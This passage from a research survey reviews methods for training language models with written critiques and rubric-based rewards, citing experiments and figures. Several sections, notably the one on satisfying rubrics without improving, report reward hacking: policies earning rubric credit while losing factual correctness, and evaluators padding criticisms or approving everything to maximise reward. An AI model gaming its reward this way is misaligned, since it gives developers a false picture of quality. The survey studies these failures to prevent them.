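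The fourth step is riskier with templated feedback. If every new answer receives the same praise, the model is just training on its own output, which gradually becomes less diverse. The researchers saw a related problem when they asked for comments praising conciseness. The model wrote shorter answers, apparently earned more praise for brevity, and then wrote even shorter ones. Training was unstable until they removed comments about length.

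The content of a comment influenced the trained model. On MATH-500, the model scored 68.5% with a favorable comment in the prompt and 17.1% with an unfavorable one. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74% of answers contained code, compared with 23% for the favorable comment.

Even so, written comments did not clearly beat grades. The starting model averaged 27.0% on five mathematics benchmarks. Its average rose to 28.8% after the third step and 38.7% after the fourth, compared with 38.4% for GRPO with scores from GPT-5-nano. The conditions also favored written comments, because the researchers had deliberately paired right answers with wrong ones. Ordinary templated feedback would offer much less contrast.

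Training a model to write the comments themselves can seriously harm its performance. When the researchers used GPT-5-nano's short comments for this method, called critique fine-tuning, average accuracy fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. More detailed critiques work better, but they also have side effects. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that training a Llama model to write GPT-4o's critiques lowered its instruction-following score from 76.9% to 55.6%.

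### A bare verdict or a full critique

A bare "this is wrong" can still discriminate between responses, so comparing it with a full critique shows how much the details add.

*CriticGEC* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on Chinese grammar correction. Qwen3-8B corrected a sentence, a specially trained critic assessed the correction, and Qwen revised it once. Qwen received the full critique in one version and only the critic's verdict of right or wrong in the other. The researchers scored the results with $F_{0.5}$, which combines precision (the share of edits that are right) with recall (the share of necessary edits that the model makes) and gives precision more weight.

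Qwen scored 19.0 out of 100 without a critic, 18.5 with bare verdicts, and 46.4 with full critiques. The bare verdicts led Qwen to fix a few more errors but also to make more bad edits, because the verdicts didn't show where the problem was.

Most of the gain from full critiques came from knowledge that Qwen lacked. The critic had learned from 253,223 critiques based on reference corrections, and it often suggested the right wording. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen on corrected sentences from similar sources, it scored 52.5 without a critic and 54.5 with one. A verdict alone couldn't have supplied this knowledge, which supports the view. But fine-tuning on corrected sentences supplied it more effectively than the critiques did.

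#### Critiques that break ties

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of critique during training. After GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training problems. When told that its solutions were wrong, the model corrected 7% of these problems. Adding the right final answer made no difference. With step-by-step critiques, it corrected 55%.

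Their training method, Critique-GRPO, uses these corrections where ordinary GRPO has no signal. If every answer in a group is wrong, the policy revises its answers using critiques, and the algorithm adds some of the revisions to the group. Suppose a group contains seven failed answers with a reward of 0 and one correct revision with a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.125. Critique-GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the revision gets an advantage of 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. The algorithm then makes the revision more likely as a response to the original problem, so the policy shouldn't need the critique later.

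The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on eight benchmarks after training. The first row is a version of GRPO that, like Critique-GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Feedback during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Scores and bare verdicts | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Scores, verdicts and the right final answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Scores and step-by-step critiques | 47.1 | 68.3 |

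For both models, bare verdicts produced a little under half the improvement that full critiques did. Qwen3-8B also reached 68.1% when it wrote its own critiques, so a more knowledgeable critic isn't always necessary.

As in the first experiment, small benchmarks strongly affect the averages. With full critiques, Qwen2.5-7B solved nine more of the 40 AMC23 problems than with scores only. Those nine problems account for nearly two-thirds of its average gain across the eight benchmarks.

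Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. Including a random revision in each group raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by 0.6 points, and preferring correct revisions added another 0.7. The largest gain, 3.1 points, came from giving more weight to those words in the revisions that the policy would have been unlikely to write. Critiques may have been necessary to produce the revisions, but how the algorithm used the revisions mattered more than including them.

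#### Tasks without a single right answer

The benefit of written criticism is less clear when quality is a matter of opinion. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to imitate people, including fictional characters and chatbot users. A judge scored each response and wrote feedback, the model tried again with the feedback in its prompt, and GRPO compared the first and second attempts. Across ten tasks, the average score was 0.726 with written feedback and 0.678 with scores alone.

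Two of the three largest gains were on tasks with a definite answer. Accuracy rose from 82% to 93% on questions about what the characters in a story believe, and from 69% to 80% on choosing the decision a character made in a novel. Results were mixed on open-ended role play, which an LLM judge scored. Scores fell from 0.541 to 0.512 for conversations between literary characters and rose from 0.423 to 0.470 for social skills in simulated encounters.

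### When feedback seems to make answers worse

Some research on real users' complaints appears to contradict the view. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compared two ways of improving answers that users had complained about. In one, a stronger model saw the original answer and the complaint. In the other, it answered the user's question from scratch. A reward model scored the answers written from scratch higher.

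In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the automated evaluators are largely at fault. They planted errors in strong answers to 500 difficult prompts, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. Two models then revised the faulty answers, either without help or with one of three kinds of simulated user feedback. The researchers tested the two vaguer kinds on a smaller sample. Another model, given the correct fix, checked whether each revision had repaired the error. The table shows the percentage repaired.

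| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Says that there is a problem | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| Identifies the problem | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| Explains how to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Both models repaired more errors as the feedback became more specific. Telling the models only that there was a problem provided about a third of the benefit of a full explanation. The weaker model gained much more than the stronger one, which could find most of the errors by itself.

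Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared Gemini 3 Flash's revisions directly, it preferred the one written without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one written with feedback in 27.2%, with the rest tied. Some of these preferences may be reasonable, because both revisions had usually repaired the error and the one written without feedback may have improved other things. But in the 205 cases where only the revision written with feedback had repaired the error, the judge preferred that revision just 54.6% of the time. A model trained on this judge's verdicts would often not be rewarded for the repair.

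Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar pattern in real conversations, where Gemini 3 Flash addressed 89% of complaints with feedback and 70% without it. This result is less reliable because the automated check agreed closely with human annotators on the planted errors but only weakly on real conversations. The check also measured whether a revision addressed the user's complaint, which favors a model that has read the complaint.

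Even specific complaints aren't always suitable for training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model select only the complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and it kept just under half. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan has given specific feedback, but a policy that learned from it might give vegan recipes to everyone.

### When the criticism is wrong

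Specific criticism can also mislead a model in ways that a stock phrase can't. In the experiment by Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, training with critiques of unrelated problems lowered the student's AMC23 score to 18.3%, from 22.5% before any training. Chang and colleagues saw similar harm when they used an untrained Qwen3-8B as the critic. Its critiques lowered the grammar score from 19.0 to 15.9, a worse result than with bare verdicts or no critic.

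Training on good critiques may make a model less likely to be misled by bad ones. In a few case studies, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues put nonsensical critiques in their student model's prompts. The critiques misled the model before training, but afterwards it ignored them and solved the problems. These critiques were obvious nonsense, though, and a false criticism that sounds plausible would be harder to dismiss.

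The AMC23 results allow a rough estimate of how much bad criticism developers could tolerate. Relevant critiques scored 5.0 points above the stock sentence, and irrelevant ones scored 8.4 points below it. If mixing the two kinds had a proportional effect, specific critiques would lose their advantage over the stock sentence once about 37% of them were irrelevant. The same calculation gives 68% for MATH-500 and 80% for AIME24, so the estimate is very uncertain. But weak critics may well exceed 37%. In the study of feedback on research papers described earlier, researchers considered only 41.5% of Qwen3-8B's comments on their own papers valid.

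## Rubrics that separate one response from another

A written critique is specific but hard to turn into a reward, while a single grade is easy to use but carries little information. A rubric combines some of the strengths of both. It lists criteria that a good response to a particular prompt should meet. A judge decides whether the response meets each one, and the developers add up the results. If $e_{ij}$ is 1 when response $i$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

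$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j e_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that asks the judge about each criterion in a separate call, to reduce the halo effect. On 100 artificial chatbot conversations with reference labels, Gemini 3 Flash, as the judge, still gave overall scores that were too high by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Criteria that every response meets

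Suppose a judge checks four answers to the Everest question against five equally weighted criteria.

| Criterion | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a temperature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses clear language | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is well organized | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives about 70 °C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions low air pressure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | **0.6** | **0.8** | **0.8** | **1.0** |

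GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Without the first three criteria, the rewards would be 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the advantages would be the same. Tripling their weight wouldn't change the advantages either. Three-fifths of the judge's work therefore has no effect on training. In algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, the three criteria do some harm, because they shrink the differences between rewards to 40% of what they would otherwise be.

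Researchers call a criterion saturated when every response in the group meets it. *RuACT* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and found that 36% of the criteria were saturated and that no response in the group met another 25%, so 61% of the criteria gave the policy nothing to learn from. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that every response in a group received the same verdict on 52–81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy.

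Some criteria are stock phrases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that "uses clear language" and "well-organized" recur across prompts, and that a policy can satisfy the second every time by opening its answer with a tidy bulleted summary. Developers can try to avoid such criteria from the start. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs the model that writes the rubric that most criteria should not quickly become "yes" for every candidate response. But a policy can learn to meet a criterion that was hard at first, so most remedies adjust the rubric or the rewards during training.

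The main objection to these remedies is that differences between rewards are easy to manufacture. The criterion "contains an even number of words" would split most groups of responses and teach the policy nothing useful. A method therefore needs evidence that its extra differences reflect quality, and that the trained policy improves by some standard other than the rubric used in training.

### Splitting a saturated criterion

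*RuACT* moves part of a saturated criterion's weight to narrower "child" criteria. Suppose every answer now mentions low air pressure. One child could require the answer to state how low the pressure is, and another could require it to explain why this lowers the boiling point. A model proposes the children from the question and the original criterion, without seeing the responses. The method keeps up to three children that some of the current responses meet and others don't. The original criterion keeps half of its weight and the children share the other half, so the topic's total weight stays the same.

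The researchers checked whether the resulting rewards agreed with a separate model's assessment of quality. They also measured reward coverage, or how widely the rewards separated the responses. As a control, they repeated the test with the child criteria shuffled.

| Rubric | Reward coverage | Agreement on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria only | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| With child criteria | 88.9% | 60.8% |
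| With shuffled child criteria | 90.4% | 53.6% |

The shuffled version separated the responses most widely but agreed least with the quality assessment, which confirms that greater spread alone is not a sign of better rewards. The real child criteria did improve agreement, but only by 3 percentage points, while they raised coverage by 23. The quality assessment also came from another language model rather than an expert.

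The effect on training was also modest. Qwen3-4B averaged 56.5% on four medical and scientific benchmarks after ordinary GRPO and 57.3% with child criteria. Giving more weight to criteria that already separated the responses also produced 57.3%.

*RuACT* did better, at 59.1%, when it also taught the policy to meet criteria that no response had met. The policy could often meet such a criterion when told about it, and adding one to the prompt raised the share of responses that met it from 1% to 91%. The method therefore uses the criterion as a hint and trains the policy to imitate, without the hint, the word probabilities it produces with it. It does this only when a response written with the hint scores higher overall than every response written without it.

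### Criteria drawn from successes and failures

Another approach is to derive new criteria from the differences between good and bad attempts. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that answer questions by searching the web. The ordinary reward was the word overlap between the final answer and a reference answer, so it couldn't distinguish a careful search from a careless one if all the attempts were equally right or wrong.

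For each question with mixed results, ARBOR has a language model compare the best attempt with the worst and with the second best. The model then drafts criteria about the search itself, such as whether the policy checked a fact before it stopped. ARBOR keeps a draft only if its scores vary enough within the group of attempts and correlate with the accuracy of the answers. It periodically merges the drafts into criteria that apply to any question. It later discards any criterion whose scores repeatedly fail to vary or no longer track accuracy.

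At each training step, a judge compares pairs of attempts on two of the general criteria. ARBOR centers the scores on zero within the group, multiplies them by 0.1 and adds them to the ordinary reward, so accuracy still has the largest effect when the attempts differ in accuracy.

The ordinary reward was the same for every attempt in 41–48% of groups, depending on the size of the policy. ARBOR introduced some variation into 32–42% of these tied groups. It did so most often when every attempt had failed, separating 54–61% of such groups, compared with 18–31% when every attempt had succeeded.

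The trained policies' average accuracy on four sets of questions, as scored by an LLM judge, was also 2.0–4.2 points higher than with GRPO. The same model had been the judge during training, but a second model's scores showed the same trend. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 1.5–2.0 points, which is more convincing because it doesn't depend on an LLM's scoring.

ARBOR's checks matter because other rubrics sometimes made the policy worse. When the researchers used a fixed rubric for each question, written from the question and its reference answer, the largest policy scored 4.1 points below plain GRPO. But ARBOR can't check a criterion directly in groups where every attempt failed, which is where the criterion is most needed, because accuracy can't show which search was better. For these groups, the method relies on the assumption that a criterion that worked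 on other questions also works here.

### Weighting criteria by what they reveal

In the Everest example, answers 2 and 3 both score 0.8, although only answer 3 gives the right temperature. Yazdani and colleagues use item response theory to separate such pairs. They treat each criterion as a test question and each response as a student of unknown ability. The probability that a response of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ is

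$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination parameter $a_j$ sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. Take two responses whose quality is half a unit below and half a unit above $b_j$. If $a_j$ is 0.2, their chances of meeting the criterion are 46% and 54%, so the verdict reveals little about which is better. If $a_j$ is 3, the chances are 7% and 93%.

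A small network predicts both parameters from the wording of the prompt and the criterion, and learns from the judge's verdicts during training. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts together, assuming quality is normally distributed. For example, suppose "gives about 70 °C" has a discrimination of 2, "mentions low air pressure" has a discrimination of 0.5, and both have a difficulty of zero. With only these two criteria and a standard normal distribution, answer 3 gets a reward of 0.36 and answer 2 gets −0.36.

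Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the rubric criteria when trained with this method than with GRPO, on average across four datasets. The method had almost no effect on two other policies, with a loss of 0.2 points on one and a gain of 0.1 on the other. Each result came from a single training run.

The discrimination parameter may not contribute much. When the researchers hid one verdict and predicted it from the others, the full model scored 79.5 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With every criterion's discrimination set to 1, the model scored 79.4.

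#### Judging half of the criteria

The same model can choose which criteria are worth checking. The information that a verdict provides about a response's quality is

$$I_j(z) = a_j^2\,\frac{\phi(u)^2}{P_j(z)\,(1-P_j(z))}, \qquad u = a_j(z-b_j),$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. For a given discrimination, a criterion that a response has a 99.9% chance of meeting provides only about 2% as much information as one with a 50% chance. The method checks the most informative criterion for the group, updates its estimates of quality, and then chooses the next one.

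When the method checked half of the criteria, the trained policy scored within 0.1 points of GRPO with the full rubric. This cut the time for a training step by 24–29% on two of the datasets. But the same version of the method had scored 1.2 points above GRPO when it checked every criterion, so it lost that lead by checking only half. GRPO's score fell by 2.3 points when it used a random half of the criteria.

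The main weakness of this evidence is that success meant meeting more criteria. On two outside benchmarks, which also use rubrics, the gains were only 0.1–0.7 points. The policies wrote shorter answers than policies trained with GRPO, so they weren't simply padding their responses to meet more criteria. But in the model, quality is whatever the criteria have in common. If most of them favor thoroughness over accuracy, a criterion that tests accuracy will look uninformative.

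### Real differences and judge errors

A criterion can also separate responses only because the judge is inconsistent, and methods that favor criteria with varied verdicts would give such a criterion extra weight.

Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, address this by having the judge check each criterion five times for every response. If $q$ is the chance that a response passes, the variance of a single verdict has two parts:

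$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{verdict}) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)].$$

The first part of the variance comes from stable differences between responses, and the second from the judge's inconsistency. Averaging five verdicts divides the second part by five. The method keeps a criterion only if there is sufficient confidence that stable differences account for at least half of the variance left after averaging, or if there is too little evidence to decide.

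On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, more than 40% of the criteria were unstable during training. Filtering them out raised Qwen3-4B's score from 46.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs. POW3R, an earlier method that gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary within the group, reached 47.7%.

This study also validated its method against human judgment better than the others did. Three experts assessed 100 samples from each of two benchmarks. The filtered training signal matched their assessments more than 95% of the time, whichever of four judges produced it, and did so markedly more often than the unfiltered signal.

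When Yin and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge's output, its verdicts became more consistent but less accurate, agreeing with the experts at least 15% less often.

#### Using more than one judge

A second judge can expose errors that the first makes every time. In *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), two judges read the whole rubric and grade each response from 1 to 5. The method, called RaRE, calculates the mean and variance $V$ of each judge's grade from the probabilities the judge gives to the five possible grades, then weights each judge by $1/(1+V)$. Suppose one judge has a mean of 4 and a variance of 0.25, and the other has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. The weights are 0.8 and 0.5, so the combined grade is 3.62, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5.

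If the judges disagree too much (by more than 1.2 points in the medical experiments), RaRE replaces the response's reward with the group average, so the response doesn't affect training. This reduces the spread of rewards instead of increasing it, on the assumption that disputed rewards are unreliable.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
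| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted, disputed responses dropped | 0.364 |

Neither plain averaging nor confidence weighting alone beat the best single judge. Both pairs beat it once the researchers dropped disputed responses.

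However, the benefit depended on the threshold. On a 1,000-prompt sample, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with no responses dropped, 0.273 with about 2% dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. It's hard to see why dropping 2% would lower the score when dropping 5% raised it, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the result.

GPT-4o mini also graded the final HealthBench answers, but RaRE still ranked first when an independent model regraded them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant over five runs. The evidence that the method improves factual accuracy is therefore weak. Dropping disputed responses may also discard cases where one judge spotted a serious error that the other missed.

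### Stretching scores within a group

Some criteria allow partial credit but still produce scores that are too close together. If a policy transcribes text from an image, for example, a transcript with one mistake and another with ten can both score above 0.9. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, stretch each criterion's scores within the group before adding them up:

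$$\tilde s_i = \ell + (u-\ell)\,\frac{s_i-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}.$$

The new range normally runs from $\ell=0$ to $u=1$. But if every response reaches a chosen threshold, $\ell$ rises to 0.5, and if none exceeds it, $u$ falls to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.50, 0.78 and 1. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 0, 0.25 and 0.5, whereas the normal range would give the best of these three failed responses a full score of 1.

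GRPO already stretches the total reward, but by then a criterion with widely spread scores may have outweighed one with a narrow range. Stretching each criterion's scores separately prevents this, but it also magnifies trivial differences, since 0.990 and 0.991 would become 0.5 and 1. This is less dangerous here than with a noisy judge because a program calculates the finely graded scores. For criteria that require judgment, the judge can give only no, half or full credit.

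The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model on three datasets. Its average score on 15 benchmarks was 0.8–1.7 points higher than when the reward depended only on the final answer. Most of the benchmarks have definite answers, so the gain is better evidence of improvement than a higher rubric score would be. But the full system also included program-checked criteria and a rule that gave no reward to responses that failed an essential criterion, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the stretching contributed.

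### Satisfying the rubric without improving

Even when a rubric separates responses well, a policy may learn to meet the rubric's criteria without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical and scientific questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of three leading models then checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met.

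During training with the weak judge, the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake was giving full credit to a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. On medical questions, the panel models preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

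The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on its being correct or avoiding a fault. It's easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could be wrong. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and language models supplied all the verdicts. But the result weakens any claim of success based only on meeting more criteria, including the claim of a 1.7-point gain from item response theory.

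Adding up the criteria makes this problem worse. As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains, a response that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. In the Everest example, a policy could earn 0.8 with a response that mentions air pressure but still gives 100 °C. Yu and colleagues' rule for essential criteria would reduce that reward to zero.

Other remedies change what the rubric covers. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write criteria from five perspectives, including those of a user, a subject expert and a teacher. One test question asked for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A single-perspective rubric required a complete list, yet an answer that briefly described a few famous companies could pass. The combined rubric rewarded answers that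 said the task was impractical and avoided unverifiable claims. Training with rubrics from several perspectives produced scores 1.7 points higher on one benchmark and 3.4 points higher on another than training with the best single-perspective rubric.

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* omits random criteria at each step so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. It scores every response in a group on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair.

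Developers can also test whether a judge's approval depends on the evidence a criterion requires. *MetaRubric* (2026) removes that evidence from a response and checks whether the judge still gives credit. For the Everest answers, this would mean deleting the sentence about air pressure and asking the judge again whether the answer mentions air pressure. If the judge still marks the criterion as met, the policy can earn that credit without the explanation.

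## Training evaluators to write specific criticism without inventing faults

A rubric covers only the faults its writer thought of. An evaluator that writes its own critique can report anything it finds, but the usual training rewards only its verdict, so it is not penalized for giving stock praise as its reasons. Researchers have therefore started to reward evaluators for matching human criticism, for prompting better revisions, or for raising points that authors accept. The main danger is that an evaluator rewarded for criticism will learn to criticize good work too.

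### Why training on verdicts produces stock praise

Developers usually train a generative reward model on pairs of responses for which people have chosen the better one. The model writes a critique and picks a response, and it gets a reward of 1 if its pick matches theirs and 0 if it doesn't. A guess will match half the time, regardless of what is in the critique. When it does, GRPO makes the whole output more likely, including the critique.

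In their study of reward models and written human feedback, Wang and colleagues measured how often a correct choice between two responses came with a flawed critique. This happened 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a reward model trained on verdicts alone. Models solving mathematics problems almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, because such problems have far more than two possible answers. Another model judged the critiques by comparing them with human ones, so some critiques marked as flawed may have made a fair point that the human annotator left out.

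In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The human annotator called one inaccurate because it mainly blamed Louis XVI's weakness. The reward model called both factually correct and praised the other for its structure and "comprehensive approach". It picked the better answer, so training on verdicts would have reinforced that praise.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

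The simplest remedy would be to have another model grade each critique, but that model may be a poor judge. On 49 critiques the researchers had labeled by hand, GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time when it judged the critique directly. It was right 86% of the time when it listed the main points of the critique and of a human critique of the same responses, then compared the two lists.

Wang and colleagues turned this comparison into a reward. Precision $P$ is the share of the evaluator's points that the human also made, and recall $R$ is the share of the human's points that the evaluator made. Their combination is

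$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An evaluator that picks the wrong response gets no reward. One that picks the right response gets a reward of 1, plus a bonus if $F_1$ is above 0.5.

Suppose a human's only criticism of an answer about the boiling point of water on Everest is that it gives the sea-level value. An evaluator that makes only this criticism has an $F_1$ of 1. If it adds four complaints about tone and layout, its recall is still 1, but its precision falls to 0.2 and its $F_1$ to 0.33, so it loses the bonus.

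The researchers had first tried rewarding recall alone. The evaluator learned to list many criticisms so that some would match, and its benchmark scores fell while its training reward rose. Even with $F_1$, long training runs taught it to repeat the same criticism, so the researchers had to instruct the comparison model to check for repetition.

Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets contain only verdicts. Wang and colleagues therefore trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two responses and the evaluator's critique. MetaRM learns from pairs that have a human critique and supplies the bonus for pairs that don't. It has to keep learning throughout the run, because the evaluator's critiques change and a frozen MetaRM becomes less accurate. When half of the pairs had no human critique, training with the updated MetaRM worked about as well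 as training with human critiques for every pair. Using the bonus on one half and verdicts alone on the other worked worse than using no bonus.

The bonus changed the evaluator's vocabulary. Its critiques of one validation set contained 4,436 distinct adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for an evaluator trained the same way on verdicts alone. "Unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated" became more common, while "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" became rarer. Longer critiques would also raise the count, so the shift in word choice is better evidence.

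The evaluator's picks improved less than its prose. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. (The paper prints an average of 64.8%, which doesn't match its own seven scores.)

Wang and colleagues then used each evaluator to train a policy. On Arena-Hard 2.0, four judge models preferred the policy trained with the new evaluator in 52.3% of comparisons on average and the other policy in 39.4%. The lead ranged from 5 to 23 points depending on the judge. The preferred policy wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result.

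This is some of the most direct evidence that a less templated evaluator trains a better policy. But the policy never received the critiques. The evaluator compared responses in a tournament, and GRPO used scores from the results, so any benefit must have come from better verdicts.

### Rewarding critiques that lead to better revisions

Developers can train an evaluator without human critiques by rewarding its critiques for their results. One model answers a problem, the evaluator criticizes the answer, the first model revises it, and a program checks the revision. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that this reward alone produced poor evaluators. Some approved too much and others criticized too much, depending on the exact reward.

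A small calculation shows why. Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Criticism leads the answering model to fix a wrong answer with probability $f$ and to spoil a right one with probability $b$, while approval changes nothing. If the evaluator gets 1 whenever the final answer is right, criticizing pays when

$$(1-p)f > p\,b, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p < \frac{f}{f+b}.$$

With $f=0.3$ and $b=0.2$, the evaluator should criticize any answer it rates as less than 60% likely to be right. Xi and colleagues' answering model got about 66% of grade-school word problems right, so an evaluator that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would do best by approving everything.

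The researchers also tried a reward of 1 for a repaired answer and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. The threshold then becomes $f/(f+0.2b)$, or 88%, and the same ignorant evaluator would do best by criticizing everything. In the experiments, the earlier reward made evaluators too cautious and this one made them too aggressive. Neither taught them to recognize both right and wrong answers, since they got worse at judging one kind as they got better at judging the other.

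*Critique-RL* trains the evaluator in two stages. In the first, the evaluator gets a reward only for judging correctly whether the answer is right. In the second, it also gets a reward when the revised answer is right. The second stage keeps a smaller reward for correct judgments and adds a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model.

One experiment used Qwen2.5-7B both to answer a set of competition mathematics problems and to evaluate the answers. Accuracy was 45.7% without criticism, 53.9% with the better of two evaluators trained only on the results of revisions, and 58.4% with the two-stage evaluator. The two-stage evaluator correctly judged 85.2% of the original answers, compared with 71.4% for the better revision-trained evaluator.

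Better verdicts account for part of this gain, because the answering model revises fewer answers that were already right. The criticism itself seems to have improved too. When the researchers told the evaluators which answers were wrong, so that only the advice mattered, the two-stage evaluator still did better. Removing the separate first stage had only a modest effect, lowering a smaller model's score by one point on the competition problems and about three on a multiple-choice set.

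#### What counts as a useful critique

Two other studies reward revisions differently. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives credit for a revision only if the original answer was wrong and the evaluator recognized this. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RCO, a method designed to work also for dialogue and summaries, where no program can check the answer. The answering model writes five revisions from each critique, and the reward is the share that a judge model prefers to the original, counting a tie as half.

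| Method | Reward for the verdict | Reward for the revision |
|---|---|---|
| *Critique-RL* | Yes, alone at first and later with a weight of 0.2 | Whenever the revision is right |
| *RefCritic* | Yes, alone at first and later with a weight of 1 | When the revision is right and the evaluator correctly rejected the original |
| RCO | No | When a judge prefers the revision to the original |

Tang and colleagues started by fine-tuning an evaluator on about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model. The evaluator then judged 80.6% of AIME 2025 solutions correctly, up from 51.8%, but its advice raised the answering model's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Its critiques often found the error but gave vague suggestions or restated the problem.

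Reinforcement learning helped more, and most of the improvement came from the reward for verdicts. The revised answers reached 19.6% with that reward alone and 21.2% when the last third of training also rewarded successful revisions. With a stronger model, the added reward raised the score on AIME 2025 by about one point and slightly lowered scores on two other benchmarks.

That seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who blame verdict rewards for stock praise. The findings probably differ partly because an evaluator can often guess from style which of two essays people prefer, but has to work through a proof or calculation to know whether it is right. The evaluator's critiques in *RefCritic* grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during training. The answering model revised only the solutions that the evaluator rejected, so better verdicts alone would have raised its accuracy.

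RCO's reward has a different weakness, because a second attempt often beats the first regardless of the critique's content. Revisions that the answering models wrote without any critique beat the originals 72.6% of the time. With critiques from Llama 3 8B, the figure was 75.8% before RCO training and 84.3% after. RCO compares several critiques of the same answer during training, which removes much of the credit that all of them get just because the model tried again. But the reward includes no check that the fault described in a critique is real.

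RCO still produced useful criticism on tasks where programs could check the results. On grade-school word problems, the answering models averaged 42.1% at first and 54.4% when they revised without help. They reached 58.1% with critiques from the untrained Llama evaluator and 71.0% with critiques from the same evaluator after RCO training.

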